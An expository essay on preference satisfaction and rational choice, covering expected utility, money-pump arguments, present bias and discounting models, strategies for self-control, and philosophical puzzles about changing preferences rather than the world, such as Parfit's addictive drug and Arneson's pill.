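# Preference satisfaction, rational action and the revision of preferences

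## What does it mean to satisfy a preference, and what does it mean to act rationally?

A person's preference is satisfied when what they prefer is the case. On a view common in economics and decision theory (the formal study of choice), acting rationally means doing what best satisfies one's preferences, whatever they are. Opponents hold that a rational person also revises their preferences through reflection, learning and experience. The dispute goes back at least to the eighteenth century, and much of it depends on words that people use loosely in everyday speech.

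### Desires, preferences and satisfaction

A desire is a want for a single thing, such as a cup of coffee or a finished paper. A preference is a want for one alternative more than another, all things considered. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, calls preferences "total" comparative evaluations because they take in everything the person counts as relevant. Suppose Bonnie would enjoy an evening out with friends but stays home because she promised to babysit. Most people would say that she preferred to go out but kept her promise anyway, whereas economists would say that she preferred to stay home, because her preference already takes the promise into account. Preferences in this sense need not be selfish. Parents buying shoes for a seven-year-old are thinking about the child's feet, not their own advantage.

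A preference is satisfied when the world matches it, whether or not the person feels pleased. A parent who would rather die than let their child die, and who dies saving the child, gets what they preferred but feels no pleasure. A person can also feel pleased while a preference is unsatisfied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) discusses a drinker who wants a gin and tonic and reaches for a bottle that holds petrol. The drinker may be content until the first sip, but the preference is unsatisfied the whole time.

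Gratification is different again, because it means acting on the desire strongest at the moment. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, describe a person who reads a mystery novel for another hour while judging that it is time to go back to a conference paper. Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will. If the person would, all things considered, rather work on the paper, reading for another hour gratifies a desire but frustrates that preference.

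### Utility and expected utility

Choices usually have uncertain results, so decision theorists put numbers on preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a long walk when the chance of rain is 60%.

| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
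| Leave the umbrella | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

The numbers 0, 5 and 10 come from a utility function, a numerical scale that represents a consistent set of preferences. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act:

EU(act) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so a walker who maximises expected utility takes the umbrella.

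The 0 and the 10 are arbitrary, like the zero and the unit of a temperature scale, but the 5 is not, because it records that this walker would be indifferent between carrying the umbrella for certain and an even gamble between the best outcome and the worst. Suppose a second walker ranks the three outcomes in the same order but minds the umbrella more, with utilities of 2 for wet, 4 for encumbered and 8 for dry and free. This walker would leave the umbrella behind if the chance of staying dry were better than one in three. The forecast puts that chance at 40%, so leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. A choice under uncertainty therefore depends on the strength of the preferences as well as their order.

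In modern usage, a utility marks only an alternative's place on a person's scale of preference, not how much pleasure it gives. Bentham and Mill used "utility" for pleasure or happiness, and the word still misleads people. Saying that a banana has more utility for someone than an apple only means that they prefer the banana, so, as Hausman points out, it is a mistake to think they choose it *because* it has more utility.

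### Consistency and the money pump

A person's preferences have to hang together before any utility function can represent them. Two conditions get most of the attention:

- **Completeness:** for any two alternatives x and y, the person prefers x to y, prefers y to x, or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if the person finds x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then the person finds x at least as good as z.

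(Expected utility needs further conditions, notably independence: if two gambles differ in a single prize, the person prefers the gamble with the preferred prize.)

Completeness is hard to defend as a requirement of rationality. Someone who knows that A is the best of five objects has no need to rank the other four. Some pairs may be impossible to rank, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives the example of the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. The encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists such incommensurable goods among four major challenges to expected utility theory. In other cases, a person has not yet thought about a comparison and may be able to rank the options by doing so. Hausman treats completeness as a limit on where the theory applies, and sees nothing irrational in being unable to rank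 two things.

The money pump is a stronger argument for transitivity. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a version in which a dean in 1955 offers a candidate three contracts: A, a full professorship at $5,000; B, an associate professorship at $5,500; and C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the extra prestige outweighs $500, but prefers C to A, because $1,000 outweighs the prestige. Starting with A, the candidate pays the dean $20 each time to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A. The candidate then has the original contract and $60 less, and would pay to make the same swaps again.

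A candidate who foresees the whole scheme can escape it. Suppose that only the last swap carries a fee. The candidate can predict that anyone holding B at the end will pay to swap it for A, so accepting the second swap means ending up with A minus the fee. The candidate prefers C to that, and so accepts the first swap, which gives C, and refuses the second.

Gustafsson answers with a scheme in which the payment comes first. In a version adapted to the dean's office, the dean begins by offering to let the candidate keep A at once for a small fee. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers B for free, and if the candidate refuses that too, the dean offers C for free. A candidate who refuses all three offers keeps A without paying. At the last stage, the candidate would take C over A. Foreseeing this, the candidate would take B over C at the stage before. The opening offer is then effectively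 a choice between B and A minus a small fee, and the candidate prefers A minus the fee. Foresight therefore leads the candidate to pay to keep A, which was available for free.

One can dispute some of the argument's assumptions, for instance that a person will always give up at least a small amount for a preferred swap. Intransitive preferences can also look almost sensible in some cases. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a person with an implanted device that has 1,001 settings, from off to agony. Each week the person may turn the dial up one notch, but never back down, and receives $10,000 for doing so. Each notch adds negligible pain, so going up always looks better than staying put, yet the person may reach a setting so painful that they would return all the money to go back to zero.

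Gustafsson also assumes that the agent's preferences stay constant throughout, and this assumption matters more here. A real candidate who noticed the cycle might change one of the three preferences. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, write that preferences can change in this way, when someone who foresees a violation of transitivity adopts a new preference to avoid it. If the money pump works, it shows that it is irrational to hold all three preferences, but it doesn't help the candidate decide which one to drop.

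### What lies behind a choice

A *derived* preference rests on a more basic preference together with beliefs about the world. The first walker prefers taking the umbrella only because of a preference for staying dry and a belief about the weather. If the chance of rain falls from 60% to 40%, leaving the umbrella scores 6 and taking it scores 5, so the walker now prefers to leave it, even though the walker's attitude to getting wet has not changed. A *fundamental* preference is a preference for something for its own sake. Strohmaier and Messerli suggest that one can be roughly identified by asking for reasons until the person can only answer that he or she just likes this more than that.

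Everyone agrees that derived preferences do and should change with information. It is much more contentious whether reason applies to fundamental preferences at all.

Economists have often avoided such questions by treating a preference as a summary of choices. Paul Samuelson began this approach, revealed preference theory, in 1938 because he distrusted talk of unobservable mental states. Its main condition is that a person who picks x when y is available never picks only y from a set that contains both. If someone's choices meet this condition, one can use them to construct a complete and transitive ranking that reproduces them. Some economists have concluded from this that they don't need to treat preferences as states of mind.

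Hausman thinks that defining preference by choice is wrong, and his best example is Romeo, who finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison. He could in fact still elope with her, so if choice defines preference, he prefers death to eloping with Juliet. Obviously he does not; he chooses death because he falsely believes she is dead. A defender can reply that economists are free to use "preference" as a technical term for whatever ranking fits the choices. Hausman answers that economists don't use it that way. When Donald Trump won the 2016 election, shares in private prisons rose sharply. To explain this, an economist has to cite investors' beliefs and their preference for higher returns, even though no one can simply choose a higher return.

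Revealed preference is also a problem for the idea of acting rationally. If whatever people choose counts as what they prefer, then the reader with the mystery novel preferred the novel, and there is no difference between gratification and preference satisfaction. Wallace and Kiesewetter note that on this reading one could interpret virtually any behaviour as an attempt to maximise utility, and that an "ought" nobody can violate is not really an "ought". People could still violate the consistency conditions, but there would be little else to criticise. To ask whether someone should revise a preference, we have to treat preferences as mental states that, together with beliefs, guide choices.

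### Hume, the economists and Anderson's three roles

David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) is the classic source for the view that reason serves given ends. It describes reason as the "slave of the passions". Hume held that a passion can be unreasonable in only two senses. It may rest on a false supposition, as when someone fears a thing that does not exist, or the person may choose means that are insufficient for the end. Otherwise, the understanding can neither justify nor condemn the passion. Hume concluded that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger.

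This account leaves only instrumental rationality, taking suitable means to the ends one has. It seems to need no standard for judging ends, but Wallace and Kiesewetter relay the objection that it still relies on an objective norm, the requirement to take the means to one's ends, which binds people whether or not they want to comply. Someone who rejects all objective norms should reject this one too, and some scholars think the historical Hume did.

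The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a madman who most wants to start a nuclear war and knows that forming the intention to press a certain button will start one. Forming that intention would make his attitudes coherent, but it hardly follows that he ought to form it. One popular response reads the instrumental requirement as a demand only for coherence, which a person can meet either by taking the means or by giving up the end. On that reading, even the least controversial principle of practical reason allows people to revise their ends, though it gives them no reason to do so rather than act on them.

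Mainstream economics adopts Hume's position as a modelling assumption. It treats preferences as "given", meaning known and fixed before the person chooses, and as rarely changing. Hausman defends this as a division of labour that lets economists set aside questions they do not study, and says explicitly that there is nothing irrational in changing one's preferences. Many economists have taken the assumption as a stronger claim. In 1977, George Stigler and Gary Becker attributed to most of their colleagues the belief that rational persuasion is no longer possible once a dispute comes down to a difference of tastes. Hausman replies with the example of Margaret, who prefers strawberry ice cream to coffee purely for the taste, then reads that strawberry ice cream has caused an *E. coli* outbreak. The example shows that her choice of cone is open to criticism, but it does not yet refute Hume,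 who would count it as a derived preference responding to a new fact.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2001), in *Unstrapping the straitjacket of ‘preference’*, observes that economists use the same concept of preference to explain what people do, to define their welfare (how well their lives go), and to define what is rational for them to do. But a parent who dies for a child acts on a preference, and perhaps rationally, though it would be odd to say that the parent's own life went better for it. So preference satisfaction could be a poor account of welfare and still be a good account of rational action. Similarly, explaining behaviour by a preference does not show that the behaviour was rational.

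### Three versions of the common view, and the rival

"Do what best satisfies your preferences" can mean at least three things, and an objection to one of them may miss the others.

1. **Act on the strongest present desire.** The reader with the mystery novel keeps reading for as long as the pull of the novel is stronger than the pull of the paper. This is gratification, put forward as a rule.
2. **Do what best serves one's present all-things-considered preferences.** The reader weighs the novel against the paper, the conference and everything else that matters now, and goes back to work if the paper comes out ahead. Hume's modern followers and most decision theorists hold something close to this, usually with expected utility as the measure.
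3. **Maximise the amount of satisfied preference over a life.** The preferences that the reader will have in ten years count as well, and the reader accepts frustration now for greater satisfaction later.

Versions 2 and 3 differ when preferences change. Suppose the reader expects to lose all interest in academic work. Under version 3 that matters now, but under version 2 it matters only if the reader now cares about what his or her later self will want. Wallace and Kiesewetter report a worry that version 3 is an unstable compromise, because if a person must count desires that he or she does not yet have, it is unclear why the desires of other people should not count too.

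Defenders of the common view often apply the rule only to preferences that would survive correct information and calm thought. This excludes the drinker's mistaken desire for the petrol. But if they also exclude desires for being objectionable in themselves, they depart from Hume, because they are judging ends by a standard that does not come from the person's own desires.

The rival claim is that rational agents also revise their preferences, including fundamental ones, and that they can do this well or badly. Its supporters can accept that people should take suitable means to their ends, but they think practical reason involves more than this. Wallace and Kiesewetter set out one consideration in support of this view, which is that many basic aims are vague. A person may want to be successful in a career and loyal to friends without being clear what either involves, and until they work that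 out, they have no definite ranking to maximise. Working it out looks like reasoning about ends. Some philosophers describe it as adjusting particular judgments and general principles to each other until they cohere, a state they call reflective equilibrium.

A follower of Hume can reply in two ways. The first is to say that fundamental preferences never change, and that any apparent change is new information acting on something the person wanted all along. Strohmaier and Messerli take this possibility seriously but reject it. The second is to accept that fundamental preferences change but deny that reason plays any part in it. On this view, people's deepest preferences shift as their appetites do with age, and such a change, like losing a taste for sweets, is neither rational nor irrational.

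## Why can following the strongest present desire defeat a person's own ends?

The strength of a desire depends partly on how near its object is. This is a problem for version 1 of the common view, the rule of acting on the strongest present desire. Someone who follows that rule can want one thing for weeks and then choose another merely because it is now within reach. Economists call such a reversal time inconsistency and study it with formulas for how the value of a reward falls with delay.

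### Discounting and reversal

To discount a reward is to give it less weight the later it comes. The standard formula is exponential:

V = A × δ^D

V is the value that the person now puts on the reward, A is its size, D is the delay in days, and δ (delta) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.95, each further day of waiting takes 5% off the value. Psychologists often prefer a hyperbolic formula, which fits the behaviour of people and other animals better:

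V = A / (1 + kD)

Here k measures how steeply the person discounts. With k at 0.2 per day, the first day of waiting takes 17% off the value, but the eleventh takes only 6% off what remains.

Suppose a person with this k can have either 100 on day 10 or 120 on day 12. On day 0, the 100 is worth 100/(1 + 0.2 × 10) = 33.3 and the 120 is worth 120/(1 + 0.2 × 12) = 35.3, so the person plans to wait for the 120. On day 5, both are worth 50. On day 10, the 100 can be had immediately, so it is worth 100, while the 120, still two days away, is worth 120/(1 + 0.2 × 2) = 85.7. The person takes the 100, although only the date has changed.

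An exponential discounter never reverses like this. On any day t up to day 10, the value of the larger sum divided by the value of the smaller is 120δ^(12−t) / 100δ^(10−t), which simplifies to 1.2 × δ² and so doesn't depend on the date. If δ is 0.95, the ratio is 1.08 on every day and the person waits. If δ is below about 0.91, the person takes the 100, as planned from the start. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved more generally that among discount functions that depend only on the distance in time, only a constant rate guarantees that people keep to their plans. This result is compatible with caring about particular dates. Someone who especially wants champagne on a birthday will want it on that date however near the birthday is, and so has no reason to change plans.

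Most economists who study self-control now use a third formula, the quasi-hyperbolic or β-δ model. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2021), in *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias*, write the value of a stream of consumption as

U = u(x₀) + β × [δ × u(x₁) + δ² × u(x₂) + …]

where x₀ is what the person consumes now, x₁ is what they consume one period later, and u is the utility of consumption within a period. The new symbol, β (beta), measures present bias. If β is 1, the model is the exponential one. If β is 0.75, everything that is not immediate loses a quarter of its value on top of the ordinary discount. With β at 0.75 and δ at 0.99 per day, the person in the example prefers the 120 up to and including day 9. On day 10 it is worth only 88, and the person takes the 100.

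The reversal costs this person 20, and it could cost more. On day 0, they would pay up to about 2 to exchange a claim on the 100 for a claim on the 120, and on day 10 they would pay up to 14 to switch back. They would then have the 100 they started with, minus the two fees. This money pump works even though the person's preferences are transitive at every moment.

Losses like these can add up over a lifetime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a woman who wants to save for a decent retirement but, each time a chance to save approaches, prefers one more trivial indulgence before she starts saving. Under version 1, she acts rationally every time, yet reaches old age without the savings she always meant to have.

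The example also damages version 2 if the person's all-things-considered preference has shifted by day 10, because under version 2 the person should then take the 100, just as under version 1. If the person only craves the 100 and still judges it better, all things considered, to wait, then taking it is a mistake under version 2, and the example doesn't damage that version.

### How strong is present bias?

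Researchers usually measure β by offering people a choice between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025) combined 86 studies in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*. For money, they estimate β at 0.938 (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) after correcting for selective reporting. For other rewards, the estimate is 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857). Present bias for real effort, such as doing a tedious task today or next week, is stronger than for money but weaker than for things people consume.

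Leaving aside the ordinary discount, which is tiny over a few days, someone with a β of 0.938 needs about 107 later to give up 100 now, and someone with a β of 0.75 needs about 133. The average participant in the money studies would therefore wait for the 120 in the example above, and the k of 0.2 implies much steeper discounting than is typical with money. If the rewards were food or entertainment, the average participant would probably reverse their preference.

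The estimates also vary widely around the average. In their earlier analysis of 62 papers, Cheung and colleagues found that 57% of the estimates for money showed present bias, 36% showed no significant bias, and 7% showed a bias towards the future. Several careful experiments had found no present bias for money, and some economists had begun to suspect that the effect came from how experimenters ran their studies. For example, participants might doubt that the later payment would arrive.

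One explanation is that people do not consume money when they receive it, so a payment today is not really an immediate pleasure. The delay before a same-day payment also seems to matter. *How Soon is Now?* reports a laboratory experiment in Kenya in which 494 participants received transfers on their mobile phones. When same-day payments arrived straight after the session, β was between 0.902 and 0.924, but the researchers found no present bias when the payments came at the close of the business day.

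The most direct test is to ask the same people twice. In *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2020) followed 697 low-income high school students in China, who chose how much food or money to receive on an earlier and a later date. On average, the students took 4.2% more food and 7% more money on the earlier date when they decided on that day than when they decided in advance. Both shifts are modest, and the larger shift for money goes against the general pattern. Choices about money also predicted the students' weight, smoking, drinking and school results better than choices about food did.

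Present bias is harder to tell from plain impatience outside the laboratory. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that, with data on real decisions, economists can often estimate the product of β and δ precisely, but not each one separately. A person who never saves may have a low β and regret not saving, or have a low δ and no regrets.

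### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

A person prone to reversals can deal with them in several ways. To compare these, suppose the person can pay a fee of 1 on day 0 for a contract that rules out taking the 100.

The *naive* chooser does not foresee the reversal. On day 0, this person plans to wait and sees no need for the contract, but on day 10 takes the 100. Strotz calls such people spendthrifts, and thinks they are the ones who resolve to give up smoking after the weekend. One objection to choosing this way is that the plan rests on a false prediction, and the person ought to know better after a few reversals. Strotz did not think the reversal itself was irrational, because he held that nobody has to follow a plan merely because it once looked best, but he thought a rational person has to take the coming conflict into account.

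The *sophisticated* chooser foresees the reversal and takes it as given. On day 0, signing the contract is worth 35.3 − 1 = 34.3, more than the 33.3 the person can otherwise expect, so the sophisticated chooser signs and gets the 120. If the contract cost 3, it would not be worth signing, and the person would plan on having the 100. Strotz calls signing the contract precommitment and planning on the 100 consistent planning. The classic case of precommitment is Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Strotz himself took his university salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although this meant forgoing interest he could have used.

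Precommitment costs money and removes options. Someone who has locked up their savings cannot reach them in an emergency, and a device that keeps people from giving in to temptation can also keep them from acting on a well-reasoned change of mind. Strotz thought uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities explained why people do not bind themselves more often.

More strangely, consistent planning can lead a person to reject an option that she always prefers to the one she chooses. Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, imagines taking a coffee break and wanting to watch one episode of a television series before going back to work. After the first episode, she will want a second, and if she watches it, she will not get her work done. Before the break, she ranks one episode best, none second and two worst. If she is a sophisticated chooser, she foresees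 the second episode and so watches none. Yet she prefers one episode to none before, during and after the break. *Is a sophisticated agent always a wise one?* (2023) gives a mathematical example of the same kind of failure, in which another plan dominates the only plan that a sophisticated agent could follow.

The *resolute* chooser makes a plan and carries it out. In the example, this person decides on day 0 to wait, buys no contract, turns down the 100 on day 10 despite preferring it, and ends up with the full 120. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice where it leaves the person at least as well off as sophisticated choice would, by their own judgement at every point in time. The coffee break meets this condition. The choice between 100 and 120 meets it only if the alternative is to pay for the contract, since waiting for free is better than paying to wait. If there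 is no contract, a sophisticated chooser would take the 100, which the person prefers on day 10, so McClennen's argument gives no reason to hold out.

The philosopher of action Michael Bratman offers a defence that covers more cases. He holds that people are planning creatures, who can achieve complicated things only if they do not reopen every plan whenever their preferences waver. He adds a condition about regret, that a person deciding whether to abandon a plan should consider how they will see the matter when the plan is over. Someone who took the 100 may well wish on day 12 that they had waited, and the woman without retirement savings certainly will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman has more recently suggested that people in such cases may be under rational pressure to change the present preference, not merely to act against it. If he is right, resisting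 temptation is sometimes a way of revising a preference.

A familiar objection to resolute choice comes from Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay a million dollars tomorrow morning to anyone who, at midnight tonight, intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. By the afternoon the money has either arrived or not, so drinking the toxin achieves nothing. McClennen and David Gauthier, who defends a similar view, accept that someone who did well to adopt the plan to drink the toxin should still drink it. Many philosophers find that absurd. Bratman can avoid this conclusion, because nobody would later regret not drinking it.

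Thoma has a more basic objection. Gauthier argues that a person should judge whole methods of deliberating by how well they serve her preferences, and then act as the best method requires. But her preferences change when she is tempted, so the method that counts as best changes too. Before she takes a break to watch a show, the best method is one that stops her after one episode. After the first episode, the best method is one that lets her watch another, perhaps with a clause allowing just this one exception.

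Thoma thinks McClennen's comparison of a person's earlier and later selves to two people cooperating is no more successful. If the selves are separate agents, the later one never agreed to anything. If they are a single agent, she has changed her mind and doesn't owe it to anyone to keep the old plan.

Thoma concludes that preferences between outcomes should not be treated as the final standard, because they can misrepresent a person's underlying desires and concerns. Suppose someone prefers to watch a second episode, though her wish to get her work done has outweighed her wish for television all along. Her preference then misrepresents what she wants, and we don't need a theory of plans to explain why she should resist it. This looks like the best account of many ordinary temptations, but it does not always favour the earlier preference. Thoma cites a woman who makes a well-informed decision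 to give birth without an epidural, then asks for one during labour. Her later preference may better reflect what she cares about.

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that plans matter so much. Somebody who starts surfing the web while writing an important memo has to stop in time to finish it. No particular second of surfing does any harm, and it makes no difference whether the person fixed the stopping time in advance. On their account, rationality requires the person to stop at some point, even though surfing for one more second would look better at each moment. The account is attractive for vague, long-running goals such as writing a book, but it helps less when a single choice, such as the one on day 10, decides the outcome.

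### Consistent neglect of the future

A person can also neglect the future without being inconsistent. For an exponential discounter whose δ is 0.5 per year, a pain of 1,000 units ten years from now has a present weight of 1,000 × 0.5¹⁰, or just under 1. This person will accept that pain in exchange for one unit of pleasure today. They planned to make that kind of trade, and the passage of time alone will never make them reverse a plan, so they have no need to bind themselves in advance. If their choice is irrational, it must be for some reason other than inconsistency.

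Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, thought it irrational to care more about one moment of one's life than another merely because of when it occurs. On his view, a person may still prefer a nearer good because it is more certain, or because they may not live to enjoy the later one. In 1970, Thomas Nagel gave a different argument for a similar conclusion in *The Possibility of Altruism*. Nagel held that if a person will have a reason to speak Italian next summer, they have a reason to study it now, whether or not they now want to. He thought that anyone who denies this fails to see the present as just one time among others in a single life.

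Equal concern for all times differs slightly from version 3, which tells people to maximise satisfied preference over a life. Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, took the ultimate good to be desirable consciousness, which he identified with happiness. He knew that a man may prefer freedom and poverty to luxurious servitude without expecting to be happier, but thought that on calm reflection people could justify such a preference only by its contribution to happiness. Someone who rejects that claim can still believe in equal concern, but has to say what people should care about equally.

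Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known case against requiring equal concern. Parfit sets out a present-aim theory, on which people have most reason to do whatever would best achieve their present aims. This is close to version 2, because in the theory's simplest form people have reason to provide for their future only if they now care about it.

The worry that version 3 is an unstable compromise applies to any theory that requires equal concern for all of one's own life but not for other people. Parfit argued that if I may ask why I should give up a pleasure for somebody else, I may also ask why I should give it up now for myself in forty years' time. Sidgwick had raised the same question. The usual reply is that I will be there to enjoy the later pleasure, so I am compensated for the sacrifice, whereas nobody compensates me for a benefit to a stranger. A supporter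 of the present-aim theory can answer that the compensation comes only later, and the dispute is about whether that matters. The economist Strotz went further and described the individual over time as "an infinity of individuals", each with its own claim.

Parfit also pointed out that hardly anyone is neutral about time. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of his example, a patient wakes in hospital with no memory of the previous day. The patient either had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday or will have nine hours of it tomorrow. Almost everyone would hope to have had the ten hours yesterday, although that means more pain over their whole life. If a mere difference in time can never matter, this hope is irrational too.

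Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan argue that a bias towards the future leads people into either regret or poor returns. The encyclopedia illustrates this with Massimo, who can have a long massage early or a shorter one later. If he takes the long one, he will later regret that it is over and that he has no massage to look forward to. If he makes a habit of waiting for the shorter one, he gets less massage over his life. The argument gives the neutral view some support, but it depends on the assumption that a person should care about the total, which a supporter of the present-aim theory need not grant.

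Strotz suspected that people find it irrational to discount the future for its remoteness because they had very strong training as children. That may be true, but it does little to settle whether such discounting is irrational, since people also learn much of their arithmetic through childhood training.

The present-aim theory can allow criticism of the steep discounter. Parfit allowed for a critical form of it, on which some aims are irrational in themselves. His most famous example is a man who is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. A supporter of this form could hold that it is irrational to care nothing about one's own old age. But this criticism no longer rests on a rule about taking the means to given ends. Thoma likewise holds that a requirement to serve preferences that one will have later, but does not now care about, may be a requirement of rationality but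 not of instrumental rationality. Anyone who calls the steep discounter irrational is judging the person's ends, which Hume said reason could not do.

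## If satisfaction is the goal, why not change the preference instead of the world?

On version 3 of the common view, people should maximise the amount of satisfied preference over a life, so the steep discounter's old age counts whether or not the discounter cares about it now. But this version doesn't restrict how preferences come to be satisfied. As Zinke explains in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, one can satisfy a preference by changing the world to fit it or by changing the preference to fit the world. If Ann has a banana and wants an apple, a friend could get her an apple or make her prefer the banana.

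Changing the preference is sometimes sensible. Zinke imagines a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't improve. Her parents could reasonably try to interest her in painting or sport. Similarly, if a couple can afford only one honeymoon, and he wants the sea while she wants the mountains, they can't both get what they want unless one of them changes their mind. In these cases, nobody could have satisfied all the original preferences. Version 3 faces a problem when a person could satisfy a preference but would find it easier to change it.

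Suppose a man lives inland and wants to live by the sea, which would give him 10 units of utility. Trying to move would take away 4 units and has a 50% chance of success. He could instead take a pill that would take away 1 unit and make him want, just as strongly, to live where he already does.

| | Try to move | Take the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Counting satisfied preferences | 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
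| Judging by his present preference | 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

If he counts satisfied preferences, he should take the pill, because even a move that was certain to succeed would score only 6. If he judges by what he wants now, he should turn the pill down even if it were free, because it gets him nothing.

### The addictive drug and the contentment pill

The best-known case of this kind is in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Someone offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire becomes painful if you don't fulfil it within an hour, but you will always have ample supplies. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of your life goes on as before.

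You would presumably rather not become an addict, and would always regret having become one. But that preference may be much weaker than the desire you would have for the drug each morning, and there would be thousands of mornings. On any theory that adds up satisfied desires, weighted by strength, the drug makes your life go better. Parfit finds this implausible, because there is nothing good about having the desire or fulfilling it. He is discussing what is good for a person, not what it is rational to do, but version 3 requires people to maximise the same sum, so it requires you to accept the injection.

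Parfit shows that we can't fix this by ignoring desires that a person would prefer not to have, because that excludes too much. Someone in great pain strongly desires not to be in that state, and would also prefer not to have that desire. If unwanted desires don't count, it can't be bad for this person to be in pain.

Parfit's solution is to count only *global* preferences, which concern your life as a whole or some part of it considered as a whole. Both before and after the first injection, you prefer a life without the addiction. The desires you have each morning don't count separately, because you already considered them when you formed the global preference.

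This deals with the drug, but not with a pill that changes the global preferences too. The philosopher Richard Arneson imagined being married to Sam, committed to family and friends, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would raise his lifetime well-being, but it would remove all these desires and leave only desires for things like casual sex, mindless work and watching television. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* adapts the case so that the pill produces a happy, obsessive reader of science who leaves Sam and never regrets it. In the adapted case, the original life was already going very well, and the new one contains even more satisfied preference of every kind, including preferences about life as a whole. Version 3 implies that one should take the pill. John Rawls complained that theories of this sort treat people as "bare persons",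 ready to give up any attachment or loyalty for greater overall satisfaction.

A supporter of version 3 might say that Arneson is being short-sighted if he refuses the pill, like someone who won't save for retirement. The essay answers that someone who doesn't save neglects preferences they will have in any case, but if Arneson refuses, the preferences he supposedly neglects will never exist. The essay recommends "preference-affecting" views, on which it is good to satisfy the preferences people have but neutral to create new ones and satisfy them.

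Version 3 could be amended this way to count the preferences a person will have whatever they choose, treat an abandoned preference as frustrated, and give no credit for preferences that the choice itself creates. The amendment gives the right answer about the pill, but it also gives no credit for the preferences created by learning an instrument or having a child, and much of what is good about either seems to depend on those preferences. One could give created preferences some weight, so that Arneson should abandon Sam only for a sufficiently large gain. The essay rejects this compromise because it still imposes on Arneson a standard that he doesn't share.

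The essay also credits the philosopher Dale Dorsey with the idea that Arneson may owe it to himself, or to his attachments, to honour those attachments. This is a natural reply for someone who thinks that all value depends on preferences, because they can say that Arneson's existing attachments have a claim on him, while the ones he could acquire from a pill have none, without claiming that philosophy is objectively better than television. However, the reply gives up the idea that a person should simply maximise satisfaction.

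Another option is to deny that the satisfactions of the two lives can be compared. Arneson thought that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. That removes the reason to take the pill, along with any reason, for the friend's sake, to prevent the accident. If satisfactions can't be compared across large changes in preference, version 3 also loses much of its point, since it was supposed to weigh the preferences of one's whole life together.

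### Can the theory say which alterations are wrong?

The problem is worse for preference utilitarianism, because it holds that the right action is the one that maximises the satisfaction of everybody's preferences. Zinke asks what the theory implies about a "preference adjustment machine", which deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and replaces them with the strongest possible preferences for whatever is the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the person passionately wants it to be even. Preference utilitarianism seems to require us to connect ourselves and everyone else to the machine.

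Zinke argues that meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have, would not stop the machine from changing what people want. Ann may want to be a pop star and also want nobody to tamper with that ambition, but the machine could change the meta-preference first, or change both at once. A preference that nobody interfere with this very preference would be harder to overcome, but the satisfaction the machine creates could outweigh that one frustration.

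Zinke then considers the rule that we should satisfy the preferences people actually have, and change them only where satisfying them is impossible. This fits most people's intuitions. It allows the parents to steer their daughter away from pop music, and it forbids the machine. But Zinke sees no way to justify the rule within preference utilitarianism, because if only the total matters, existing preferences have no priority. The obvious justifications appeal to autonomy or to being the author of one's own preferences, which are not goods in themselves under the theory.

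A preference utilitarian can still object to tampering because of its side effects, such as the loss of trust when people manipulate one another. These are good practical reasons, but they don't explain what would be wrong with a machine that had no side effects. Version 3 doesn't explain this either. It gives us no way to distinguish a person who outgrows an ambition from one who has it removed, or either of them from a person whose hopes have shrunk to fit what is available. Philosophers call preferences of this last kind adaptive preferences.

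### Valuing the object or valuing the satisfaction

The two rows of the table rest on different ideas of what is valuable, which Rabinowicz and Österberg debate in *Value Based on Preferences* (1996). On Österberg's *satisfaction interpretation*, the valuable thing is that a preference be satisfied, while on Rabinowicz's *object interpretation*, it is whatever the preference is for.

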